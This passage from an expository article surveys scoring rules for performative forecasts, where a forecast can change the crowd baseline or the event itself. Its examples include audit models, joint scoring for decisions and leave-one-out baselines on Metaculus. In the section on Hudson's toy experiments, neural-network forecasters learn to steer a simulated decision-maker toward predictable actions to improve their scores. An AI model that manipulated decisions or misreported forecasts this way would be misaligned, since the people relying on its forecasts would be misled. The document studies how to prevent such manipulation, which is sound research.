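The paper also examines how common such cases are by drawing f at random from a broad class of smooth functions. With probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. At a fixed point, a small change in the report has only a second-order effect on accuracy, so the slope of the expected score is the slope of f multiplied by the forecaster's stake in the event. For the fixed point to be the best report, this product must be zero, which requires either that the report has no local effect on the event or that she has no stake in it. Under the Brier score, she has no stake only at 0.50. A random smooth function almost never has a fixed point where either condition holds.

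The theorem requires the slope of f to vary continuously, so it does not apply where most reports have exactly no effect, as with weather forecasts. It also excludes reports of 0 and 1, where an honest report can be optimal. It proves only that the error is not exactly zero.

### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on the slope of f and on the scoring rule. In the notation of the previous section, G′(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event and G″(p) is the curvature of the score. For a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove is

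|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)|/G″(p)

for any best report p at which the functions are smooth. If p is the best report, moving it slightly towards f(p) cannot raise the expected score. Such a move improves accuracy at a rate proportional to G″(p) and to the size of the error. The move can be unprofitable only if it costs her at least as much through its effect on the event, and that cost is at most her influence times her stake.

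Under the Brier score, the ratio |G′|/G″ is the report's distance from one half, so the error is at most half the slope. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, as it does at 0.95 in the running example, the error equals the slope times that distance.

For the log score, the ratio is p(1 − p) multiplied by the absolute log odds of p. It peaks at about 0.22, when the report is near 0.82 or 0.18, so the largest possible error is less than half the Brier score's. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* summarises this result as an error of up to roughly a fifth of the slope. In the running example, the best report under the log score, found numerically, is about 0.87, and the event probability is about 0.818. The error is 0.054, compared with 0.1125 under the Brier score. The log score's infinite penalty also rules out a report of 1.00 in this example.

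A report can have a small error and still be far from an honest one. The distance between the best report and the fixed point can be as large as the error divided by one minus the maximum slope. In the running example that is 0.1125/0.75 = 0.15, exactly the gap between 0.95 and 0.80. This bound becomes uninformative as the maximum slope approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that rises from nearly 0 with a slope just below 1 and flattens out at its only fixed point, 0.80. With a slope of 0.97, the best report under the Brier score is 0, which is within 0.024 of the event's resulting probability but 0.80 away from the only honest report.

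### What the simulations found

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best reports numerically. For yes-or-no events, they used linear functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the position of the fixed point. Under both the Brier and log scores, the worst error matched the theoretical bound for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes, the worst error fell because the report cannot go beyond 0 or 1 and the event's probability follows the report more closely as the slope increases.

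A second set of simulations used the Brier score and five possible outcomes. The report was a list of five probabilities, and a random matrix turned it into the actual probabilities. The calculation did not finish within two minutes for 52 of the 1,000 random matrices, which left 948. Error was the Euclidean distance between the reported and actual probabilities. For a yes-or-no event this distance is √2 times the difference in p, so the error of 0.1125 in the running example would be 0.159 on this measure. The average error was 0.100, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point.

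The error correlated only moderately with the strength of the forecaster's influence, at about 0.31. It correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from a uniform forecast, which gives all five outcomes the same probability. This fits the yes-or-no case, in which a forecaster whose fixed point is one half has no reason to misreport as long as her influence is modest.

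The averages do not estimate how much real forecasters would misreport. The paper's regression line implies an average influence of about 0.56, where 1 means that a change in the report can shift the outcome probabilities by the same distance. Few published forecasts are likely to have that much effect. However, the simulations show that large errors can occur without a specially chosen function, at least when influence is strong.

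### Misreporting under the threat of an audit

An obvious response is to punish forecasters who are caught misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds such punishment to a model of yes-or-no forecasts. An audit imposes an expected penalty that grows as the report moves away from q, the event's probability before the forecaster reports.

In Chan's drift model, the event moves part of the way towards the report, as in the running example. In the reversion model, an extreme forecast pulls the event back towards 50%. For example, if everyone expects a candidate to win, some of her supporters may not bother to vote. In both models, if q lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is not one half, reporting q is not even a local optimum under any strictly proper score. This holds however large the audit penalty is, because the expected penalty is flat at q. A tiny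 misreport therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, while its benefit is proportional to its size.

A costly audit does make the misreport smaller. Under the Brier score and the drift model, with an expected audit cost of (k/2)(p − q)², the best report is

q + a(2q − 1)/(k + 2 − 4a),

provided that k + 2 − 4a is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With q = 0.80, a = 0.25 and no audit, this gives 0.95, as before. Setting k to 1 lowers the report to 0.875, and bringing it down to 0.81 takes a k of 14.

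Chan also computed the best reports numerically for the Brier score, the log score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. Under drift, the best reports were too high when q was above one half and too low when it was below. Under reversion, the opposite was true. The log score performed worst of the three under reversion, while under drift none was best for every q. Someone who doesn't know how the public will react therefore can't tell which of these scores will distort forecasts least.

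The reversion model also shows why the definition of honesty matters. If q is 0.80 and the forecaster reports 0.80, the event's probability falls to 0.692, so the report that Chan counts as honest is wrong by almost 11 percentage points. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, about 0.734. With no audit, the best Brier report is about 0.68, which leaves the event at about 0.76. An audit that pushed her towards 0.80 would cause her to overshoot the fixed point. Under drift, q is the fixed point, so the two definitions agree. Chan acknowledges that what counts as manipulation is unclear when a forecaster changes the event whatever she reports.

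### Baseline influence and outcome influence compared

In the running example, the two kinds of influence push the report in opposite directions, to 0.76 and 0.95. That opposition depends on the numbers chosen, so an observer could not tell from the direction alone which incentive moved the report. If the crowd were at 0.90 instead of 0.60, a forecaster with a quarter of the baseline's weight would report 0.82, which is also closer to certainty than her belief.

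The two kinds of influence differ more reliably in their consequences. Shading a report against a baseline makes the crowd's forecast less accurate but does not affect the event. A report of 0.95 that influences the event misleads readers by 11 percentage points and also makes the event nearly 4 percentage points more likely. If the event is a bank run, depositors face that added risk even if they never saw the forecast.

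| | Report moves only the baseline | Report moves only the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Term that creates the distortion | The baseline's score | The forecaster's own score |
| Direction of the misreport | Towards the crowd, if the baseline is an average that includes her | Towards certainty, if the event follows her report |
| What scales it under the Brier score | Her influence times the baseline's error | Her influence times her report's distance from one half |
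| Best report in the example | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Expected gain from misreporting | 0.0015 | 0.01125 |
| Event's probability | Stays at 0.80 | Rises from 0.80 to 0.8375 |
| Who bears the harm | People who rely on the forecaster's report or the crowd's | People who rely on her report, and everyone the event affects |
| Is an honest report well defined? | Yes, it is her belief | Only as a fixed point, of which there may be one, several or none |

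## When a report moves both the baseline and the outcome

People read crowd forecasts and act on them, so a forecaster who moves the crowd's forecast may also change the event's probability. Her report p then affects her relative score in three ways: as her own forecast, through the baseline b(p), and through the event's probability f(p).

### One formula for both effects

Her own expected Brier score is −(p − f)² − f(1 − f), and the baseline's is −(b − f)² − f(1 − f). Subtracting the baseline's score from hers gives

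−(p − f)² + (b − f)².

Under an absolute score, the predictability term f(1 − f) gave the forecaster a reason to push the event's probability towards 0 or 1. The term cancels under a relative score, because a more predictable event improves the baseline's expected score exactly as much as hers. She gains instead from a wide gap between the baseline and the event's probability, and she can widen it by moving either one.

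At an honest report, where p = f, the slope of this expression in p is

2(b − f)(b′ − f′).

Like the earlier calculation for baseline influence, this one is not a published theorem. It implies that an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be her best only if the baseline is already right or the baseline and the event respond to her report at the same rate.

More generally, any best report inside the scale satisfies

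p − f = b′(b − f) + f′(p − b).

When she cannot affect the event, f′ is zero and this becomes the earlier condition for baseline influence. When she cannot affect the baseline, the error in her report is her influence on the event times the distance from her report to the baseline. Under the absolute score, that distance was measured from 50%, because a constant forecast of 50% scores −0.25 whatever happens, so an absolute Brier score creates the same incentives as a relative score against 50%.

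### Three baselines for the same event

The event from the previous section has probability f(p) = 0.60 + 0.25p if the forecaster reports p. Her only honest report is 0.80, which makes the event 80% likely. The table shows how her best report depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Best report | Event's probability | Expected score if honest | Expected score at the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
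| None (absolute score) | 0.95 | 0.8375 | −0.1600 | −0.1488 |
| Fixed at 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.8250 | 0.0400 | 0.0450 |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.78125 | 0.0225 | 0.0253 |
| 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25p | 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

When the baseline is fixed at 0.60, she exaggerates less than under the absolute score, because 0.60 is closer to her report than 0.50 is. She still makes the event more likely, which moves its probability further from the baseline.

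Against a fixed baseline of 0.95, the forecaster reports 0.725, which makes the event less likely. It also makes the event less predictable, since f(1 − f) rises from 0.160 to 0.171. A forecaster with an absolute score would never make the event less likely here, but she does because it worsens the baseline's score more than her own.

The last baseline is a crowd average in which her report has a quarter of the weight. The baseline and the event's probability both move by 0.25 per unit of her report, so the gap between them stays at 0.15 whatever she reports. She can improve only her own accuracy, so honesty is best. Her own score, taken alone, would still reward a dishonest report. If she raises her report slightly from the honest 0.80, her expected score rises, but the baseline's expected score rises at the same rate and cancels the gain.

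A platform could not rely on this cancellation without knowing how strongly the event responds to each forecaster. Another way to obtain a baseline that follows the event is to collect a separate forecast for each action people might take in response.

### Joint scoring rules

Hudson illustrates the approach with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If a forecaster gives a single number, any report above 70% leads to extra care and is then wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Her best report is exactly 70%, which leaves the patients without extra care and is wrong by 20 points.

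The unit could instead request conditional predictions of the risk with and without extra care. A report then cannot change the probability it describes, but it can still change which action the unit takes. An honest forecaster reports 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the unit provides the care, and her expected Brier score is −0.16. If she falsely reports that extra care raises the risk to 95%, the unit withholds it. Her 90% forecast is then accurate, and her expected score rises to −0.09. The unit doesn't discover the lie because it never observes these patients with extra care.

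The same problem affects decision markets, in which people trade on what would happen under each possible decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that the markets for decisions not carried out are void, so traders can distort them without losing money. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster removes the problem if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer need not specify how good or bad each one is.

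Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others' average score for the chosen action. These relative scores always add to zero. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only her own. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would have chosen with full information, and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. Honest reporting on all the actions is always an equilibrium.

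The proof begins by showing that everyone expects a score of zero in equilibrium. A forecaster can guarantee at least zero by being honest, since no rival can expect to beat the truth, and the scores add up to zero, so nobody can expect more. The rest of the proof rules out two kinds of lie:

- If forecasters oversell a poor action so much that the decision-maker takes it, one of them can tell the truth about it without changing the decision, because the decision-maker still believes the rosier forecast. She then expects a positive score, which is impossible in equilibrium.
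- If a forecaster undersells the best action, a rival can report it honestly. The decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast and takes the action, and the rival again expects a positive score.

In the intensive care example, suppose two forecasters both claim a 95% risk with extra care. If one switches to her honest estimate of 20%, the unit provides the care. Her own expected Brier score falls from −0.09 to −0.16, so under an absolute score she would do worse by correcting her report. But her relative score rises from zero to (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56.

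The two-channel formula explains why she has no stake in the decision when her rival is honest. The rival has given an accurate forecast for each action, so changing the action moves the event's probability and the baseline by the same amount. The gap b − f is zero whichever action the unit takes.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only scores of this form can work. The designer may add a term that depends on the other forecasters' reports, which is harmless for the same reason a fixed baseline is harmless in the ordinary case. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

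The guarantee is weaker for actions that the decision-maker rejects. Forecasters have no reason to lie about them, but they also face no penalty for small lies. A forecast can also influence the outcome when the actions are described too vaguely. For example, someone choosing between restaurants might ask how much she would enjoy each one without saying what she would order, and the forecast could then affect her order. More detailed descriptions reduce this influence but create more options. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search them efficiently by repeatedly dividing the set in half and asking which half leads to the better result.

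### What the toy experiments tested

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. Each problem had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with higher expected utility according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training account for how each forecast affected the decision, so that the models could learn to manipulate the decision.

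The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of the relative score. One scored the model against an identical copy. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts and scored them against each other.

Models with ordinary training became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped improving. Under both relative scores, accuracy across all actions and her utility kept rising. Hudson reports that the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

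The second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the link between forecast and decision from the training calculation. The version with two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the link, but not over the identical copy.

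The results held when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, used more than two forecasters or changed how the decision-maker combined their reports. However, the training calculation treated the competing forecast as fixed at each step. The experiments therefore tested whether a relative score removes the incentive to influence the outcome, but the model had no way to influence the baseline.

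### If one forecaster can move another's report

Hudson's argument takes the other forecasters' reports as fixed. Suppose instead that a rival can see a forecaster's report and copy it before the deadline. Both have claimed a 95% risk with extra care, and she corrects her forecast to 20%. The rival copies the correction, the unit provides care, and both score zero. This removes the expected reward of 0.56 for exposing the lie, so neither forecaster has a reason to expose it.

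If she can mislead her rival, she may even gain by hiding a good treatment. For example, she might plant false evidence that leads him to report a 50% risk with or without extra care. The unit has few staff, so it provides extra care only if the care appears to help. If she honestly reports a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the unit provides it, and she expects a relative score of (0.50 − 0.20)² = 0.09. If she instead reports 50% with care and 90% without, the most favourable forecast for each action is 50%, so the unit sees no benefit and withholds the care. Her 90% forecast is accurate, and she expects a score of (0.50 − 0.90)² = 0.16.

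The forecaster hides a treatment that would reduce the risk of death from 90% to 20% because her rival is more wrong about untreated patients than about treated ones. She would have the same incentive if her rival were ignorant and she had not misled him. Hudson's theorem excludes both cases by assuming that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves relaxing the assumption of shared information to future work.

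### From the crowd's forecast to the event

Most crowd forecasts are unconditional and public. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that economic forecasts influence market prices and election forecasts influence turnout. The paper traces concern about this to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

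*Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how this can happen with prediction-market odds. Investors use public odds to make decisions that shape the market conditions the US Federal Reserve responds to. In foreign affairs, odds on a war or ceasefire can influence which scenarios governments and companies prepare for, whether or not the odds are accurate. The causal evidence is much weaker, and the paper concludes that nobody can say definitively whether market odds hastened Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. The evidence about AI forecasters is no stronger. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing evaluations do not yet establish that AI forecasts affect outcomes in this way.

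Suppose a forecaster can affect the event only through the crowd's forecast. Let k be the change in the event's probability per unit of change in that forecast. If her report has weight w in the crowd average, her outcome slope a is wk. For a straight-line response with an honest fixed point q, the same calculation as before gives her best report as

p* = q + (w − a)(c − q)/(1 + w − 2a),

provided that w is below 1, the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. As before, c is the crowd's forecast without her. Setting a to zero gives the formula for baseline influence alone, and setting w to zero gives the best report against a fixed baseline.

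The next table uses w = 0.25, an outside crowd at 0.60 and an event that is 80% likely when she reports 0.80.

| Event's response to the crowd's forecast, k | Best report | Crowd's forecast | Event's probability | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.743 | 0.636 | 0.814 | 0.0043 |
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.0015 |
| 0.4 | 0.771 | 0.643 | 0.797 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0 |
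| 2 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.0075 |

When k is between 0 and 1, the event's probability moves in the same direction as the crowd's forecast, but by less. Shading her report downward lowers both, so the gap between them grows less than it would if the probability were fixed. When k is above 1, the probability moves more than the crowd's forecast does, and she gains by exaggerating.

A negative k strengthens the incentive to shade. A low report reduces the crowd's forecast and makes the event more likely, and both effects widen the gap between the forecast and the event's probability. This happens with self-defeating forecasts. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of a prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk, which can lead to a triage decision that makes the prediction false.

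These calculations assume that she cares only about her relative score. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders who also have a stake in a decision that depends on the market's forecast. Such a trader might accept a poor score to get the decision she wants, and under some conditions this makes the market worse at combining information.

### Traders who decide the outcome

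Some forecasters can directly affect the event they forecast. A member of Congress, for example, may trade on the result of a vote and then take part in it. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model two such traders, Alice and Bob, each with useful private information.

The market price starts at 0.50. Alice trades first and moves it to a new price. Bob may or may not turn up to trade after her. Afterwards each votes 0 or 1, and the outcome is the average of their votes: 0, one half or 1. The market uses a scoring rule to pay each trader the score of the price they set minus the score of the price they replaced. This is a relative score whose baseline is the previous price.

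Under the Brier score, a trader who has raised the price gains more the higher the outcome is. If Alice moves the price above 0.50, she therefore votes 1 regardless of her private information. Bob can predict this. He can either vote 1 too, which makes the outcome 1, and move the price to 1, or vote 0, which makes the outcome 0.50, and return the price to 0.50. Either way his forecast is perfect, so he chooses the outcome further from Alice's price. He votes 1 if her price is below 0.75 and 0 if it is above. Under the log score, the threshold is 0.80.

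If Bob is likely to trade and Alice thinks his information probably favours 1, she sets the price at exactly 0.75. They both vote 1, and she earns 0.1875 while he earns 0.0625. Their votes no longer depend on what they know. If she thinks his information probably favours 0, she sets the price at 0.25 and they both vote 0. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob don't need to communicate.

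The model assumes that Bob votes honestly if he stays out of the market, and the price becomes informative only if he is very likely to stay out. When Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that his information favours 1, he must be absent more than about 95% of the time before she does better by reporting the outcome she really expects. *Trading on a Rigged Game* (2016), a later paper on the model, again finds that prices are informative when some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade, and that the equilibria are collusive when all of them are likely to trade.

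Whenever Bob trades, the final price equals the outcome. Anyone who checked only the price's accuracy would think the market had worked perfectly, even though the traders had created the outcome they forecast. The model is deliberately extreme because each trader controls half the outcome, so it does not describe a national election in which one trader has one vote among millions.

Traders had a similar opportunity in a real market in 2026, when the prediction market Polymarket introduced a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. A trader could buy the contract and then buy or sell enough Bitcoin just before the deadline to change the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before the deadline.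 Part of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the trades were not responding to news.

When the market gave one side a 90–100% chance just before the deadline, that side normally lost about 1% of the time. It lost 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of Bitcoin trading went against it. Dai and colleagues used profits to identify 821 accounts as likely manipulators, so some may simply have been lucky. The accounts' combined gains were $8.2 million in the affected periods over two months.

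Polymarket later changed the contract to use an average price over the final minute, which made a last-second trade much less effective. After the change, bursts against the favoured side overturned the result no more often than trading in normal periods did. This is better evidence of earlier manipulation than the fall in the accounts' profits, because profits from luck would have disappeared too.

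### When the effect on the event is small enough to ignore

The analysis of baseline influence alone is accurate when a forecaster's report moves the event's probability much less than it moves the baseline. Suppose a forecaster has a quarter of the crowd's weight, and the event's probability moves a tenth as much as the crowd's forecast. Her best report is then 0.7625, compared with 0.76 when the event does not respond at all, and the event's probability changes by less than 0.1 percentage points.

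A forecaster can't ignore her effect on the event just because it is small, since her effect on the baseline may be smaller still. A well-known analyst might have a thousandth of the weight in a large crowd but reach the public through a newspaper column. If her outcome slope is 0.01, she should slightly exaggerate her disagreement with the crowd. If she considered only her influence on the baseline, she would instead shade her report towards the crowd's forecast. Her best report is about 0.802, so ignoring her effect on the event would change her forecast little. The mistake could matter more for the event if its consequences are severe.

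Thresholds are a greater danger because a small change in the forecast can have a large effect if it crosses the threshold, while most changes have none. Suppose officials intervene whenever the crowd's forecast exceeds 0.63, and their intervention reduces the event's probability from 0.80 to 0.20. The outside crowd is at 0.60, and the forecaster again has a quarter of the weight. If she considered only her effect on the baseline, she would report 0.76 and move the crowd to 0.64, so the officials would intervene. Once she takes their response into account, her best report is 0.72. This moves the crowd to exactly 0.63, so the officials don't intervene and the event's probability stays at 0.80.

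## How a forecast enters a crowd baseline

A forecaster's weight in the baseline, w, can come from the platform including her forecast when it computes the crowd's, and from other people changing their forecasts after seeing hers. The platform can remove the arithmetic effect by changing its formula, but it has much less control over the behavioural one.

### Averaging forecasts and averaging scores

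Suppose the platform takes the plain average of N forecasts, hers included, and subtracts that average's Brier score from her own. Her weight is 1/N, so the general distortion formula puts her best report at a distance of

(c − q)/(N + 1)

from her belief. In the running example, where she believes 0.80 and the others average 0.60, her best report is 0.76 in a crowd of four and about 0.798 in a crowd of a hundred.

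The other members have the same incentive. If all members shade, each taking the others' shaded reports into account, each report settles at (1 − 1/N) times the member's own belief plus 1/N times the average belief. Four members who believe 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 would report 0.7625, 0.6125, 0.6125 and 0.6125. These reports average 0.65, the same as honest reports would. Universal shading therefore doesn't change this crowd's forecast, but it makes the members' beliefs look more alike than they are. The average is distorted when only some members shade.

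A platform could instead average everyone's scores, hers included, and subtract the result. This looks like the same design, but it does not distort her report. Her own score makes up 1/N of the average, so subtracting the average leaves

(1 − 1/N) × (her score − the average of the others' scores).

Including a forecaster in the crowd baseline makes her payoff smaller but doesn't change which report is best for her. The other forecasters' scores don't depend on her report, and multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive constant leaves it strictly proper.

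With the Brier score, the average of several squared errors equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the reports. A score relative to the average forecast therefore equals a score relative to the average score, minus that variance. The forecaster shades her report towards the crowd because doing so reduces this penalty for disagreement. The table assumes that the three other members all report 0.60.

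| Report p | Expected score relative to the average score | Variance of the four reports | Expected score relative to the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 0.76 | 0.0288 | 0.0048 | 0.0240 |
| 0.80 | 0.0300 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 |
| 0.90 | 0.0225 | 0.0169 | 0.0056 |

### Medians

A report's exact value affects the median only if the report is near the middle. Suppose four other forecasters are at 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70. If our forecaster joins them, the median of the five reports is 0.62 whether she reports 0.63 or 0.99. She believes 0.80, so shading her report to 0.76 would lower her expected accuracy without moving the baseline, and she does best to report honestly. If she believed 0.60, any report between 0.58 and 0.62 would be the median and would earn exactly zero, so an honest report would still be a best report, but so would any other in that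 range.

With an even number of reports, the usual median is the average of the middle two, so each of those has half the weight and the others have none. If three others are at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85, her report of 0.80 is one of the middle two. Her best report is then about 0.733. Averaging all four forecasts would give each member a quarter of the weight.

Good Judgment Open subtracts the median of all active users' daily Brier scores, including the forecaster's own. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, this median is the score of the median forecast, because whoever has the middle forecast also has the middle score, whichever answer is right. With an even number, the rule averages the two middle scores instead of the two middle forecasts, which removes the distortion in the last example. The forecaster in that example receives half the difference between her score and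 that of the person at 0.60, and an honest report maximises this. So on a single day of a yes-or-no question, including her in the median does no harm. The argument does not extend to questions with several possible answers, where who has the middle score may depend on which answer is right.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* identifies a separate flaw in this platform's scoring, which gives extra weight to the days before an early resolution. This weighting would distort reports even if the baseline were constant. Metaculus avoids the problem by scoring the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero, so every day has the same weight.

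### Leaving the forecaster out

Metaculus now compares forecasters by their Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question. Its older Relative score compared the forecast with the median of all other predictions. Both scores use leave-one-out baselines, and both reward honesty as long as nobody else reacts to the report. If the three other forecasters are at 0.60, the forecaster in the running example gets a Peer score of about +29 if the event happens and −69 if it doesn't, so she expects about +9. The four Peer scores always add up to zero.

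In explaining the points system it retired in late 2023, Metaculus said that comparing a player with the community's average forecast means subtracting the average's score, which it described as "adding a constant". That score is constant only if the average excludes the player's forecast and she doesn't influence the other forecasters, a condition that is easy to miss.

Both kinds of leave-one-out baseline are proper, but they treat copying differently. Suppose two forecasters report 0.40 and 0.80, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, reports their average, 0.60. She earns zero if the baseline is the Brier score of the others' average forecast. If the baseline is instead the average of their Brier scores, she earns 0.04 whether or not the event happens, which is the variance of the others' forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that, in general,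 copying the average forecast is at least as good as not forecasting when the baseline averages scores. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction, its published crowd forecast, at the start of many tournament questions to prevent copying.

### Wagering mechanisms

In a wagering mechanism, each forecaster reports a probability and stakes money, which is then redistributed according to everyone's scores. The weighted-score mechanism (Lambert and colleagues, 2008) pays each participant her stake times the difference between her score and the stake-weighted average of all scores, including hers. In *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) write the same payoff using the average of the others' scores instead, and multiply by the others' share of the total stake. With equal stakes, this share is the 1 − 1/N derived above. The payoffs add up to zero, so the organiser doesn't have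 to provide a subsidy.

Because the mechanism averages scores, the uninformed forecaster at 0.60 can also make a riskless profit, which economists call arbitrage. A no-arbitrage mechanism from 2014 removes this opportunity but, according to Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, loses "normality", meaning that a participant's expected payoff may rise when another participant improves. Their own mechanism has the same trade-off. It has two versions, one that averages the other participants' scores and one that scores their average forecast.

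For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.80 might face rivals at 0.60 and 0.95, whose average of 0.775 is almost right in her view. If the second rival moves from 0.95 to 0.80, the average falls to 0.70. Her expected score against the average forecast rises from 0.0006 to 0.01, because the rivals' errors no longer cancel. Her expected score against their average score falls from about 0.031 to 0.02. She can't raise her expected score by misreporting under either rule, but she would gain from correcting the second rival only if she were scored against the average forecast.

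Luo and colleagues apply wagering to large language models. Each model submits a prediction and a stake, and the system weights the predictions by their stakes when it combines them. Under the older mechanism, a participant who expects to beat the others should stake as much as possible, and one who doesn't should stake nothing, so the stakes contain little information about how good a model is. The multiplier also biases a participant's report if the others' stakes are informative about the outcome. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a forecaster stakes 1 while three better-informed participants stake 2 each when the event is going to happen and 1 each when it isn't. Her multiplier is then 6/7 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. If she believes 0.80 and can't see the stakes, her best report is about 0.82. In general, this bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants.

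The mechanism drops the multiplier, uses a leave-one-out baseline and charges each participant an amount proportional to the square of her stake. She then does best by predicting honestly, whatever the stakes turn out to be, and by choosing a stake proportional to her expected advantage over the baseline. The payoffs no longer add up to zero, so the organiser may lose money, but the maximum possible loss does not grow with the number of participants.

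The experiments combined predictions from four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on question-answering benchmarks and a synthetic forecasting task. The combined predictions were about as accurate as those of centralised methods with access to the internals of all the models. The researchers froze the models and trained only a small network that set the stakes. This tested whether a model can learn to recognise when it has an advantage, but not whether it would learn to misreport under a worse baseline, because the predictions could not change.

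Leave-one-out baselines protect against a forecaster who acts alone. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tries to extend the protection to groups by pairing forecasters at random and subtracting the partner's score from each forecaster's own. Whatever her partner reports, a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting honestly. Edwards also claims that no group can raise its members' expected scores by colluding, but the proof holds the partner's report fixed, so it does not cover agreements in which both partners change their reports.

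Suppose two partners believe the probability of an event is 0.80 and 0.60. If both report honestly, each expects a score of 0.04. If they agree to report 0.85 and 0.55, each expects 0.06, because each thinks the other has made a bigger mistake. Either could do even better by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly, so they would need a way to enforce it. But the example shows that leaving a forecaster's number out of her own baseline is not enough if she can influence someone whose number is in it.

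### Does a large crowd solve the problem?

Some scores build the baseline from a market among the forecasters. In *Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User’s Bets Against a Market Consensus*, Johnstone, Jones and colleagues (2021) score a forecast by the profit of an imagined investor who uses it to bet against the price at which all the competing forecasts would balance. They prove that the incentive to "hedge or fudge" disappears when there are enough forecasts.

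Johnstone's *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007) presents an earlier version of the idea with a similar property. It models a closed betting tournament in which each forecaster tries to maximize long-run wealth. The rule is not proper, unlike Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive score, which it builds on, but near-honest reporting is an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

In the Brier calculation for a plain average, which concerns a different score, the gain from shading similarly becomes negligible as N grows.

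However, N must include only people who form their own views. Suppose 96 of the hundred members keep their forecasts equal to the published average. The average then settles at the mean of the other four forecasts, and our forecaster again has a quarter of the weight. Leaving her out of her own baseline barely helps, because it still includes the 96 followers, whose forecasts each move by a quarter of any change in hers. Her best report is about 0.76, whether the platform averages the others' forecasts or their scores.

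Followers who copy once and never return have the opposite effect. Their old forecasts stay in the average and dilute every new one. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* suggests this is common, since people who forecast the community average on many questions tend not to update, and calls the resulting crowd forecasts "sticky". A sticky crowd forecast gives the forecaster little reason to shade her own forecast, but it is also slow to reflect what she knows.

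### When other forecasters copy her

People may also copy the forecaster directly, especially if she has a good record. If everyone else moves a quarter of the way from their own forecast to hers, a leave-one-out baseline has w = 0.25, the same as if she made up a quarter of the average, and her best report is 0.76. In a crowd of a hundred, counting her own forecast as well would raise the weight only to 0.2575, so leaving it out removes less than a thirtieth of her influence.

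Her incentive to shade also depends on how the others copy her. If a quarter of them adopt her forecast outright and the rest ignore it, the average of the others' forecasts still moves by a quarter of any change in her report, so she still shades when she is scored against that average. But if the platform averages the others' scores instead, as Metaculus does for the Peer score, the copiers' scores always equal hers and cancel out. She is left with three-quarters of the difference between her score and the average score of those who ignored her, so honesty is best again. This result requires the number of copiers to stay the same whatever she reports, and it fails if people move only part of the way towards her. A platform that sees its members' forecasts converge would therefore need to know how they converged to tell whether its score was still proper.

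### Early reports and later baselines

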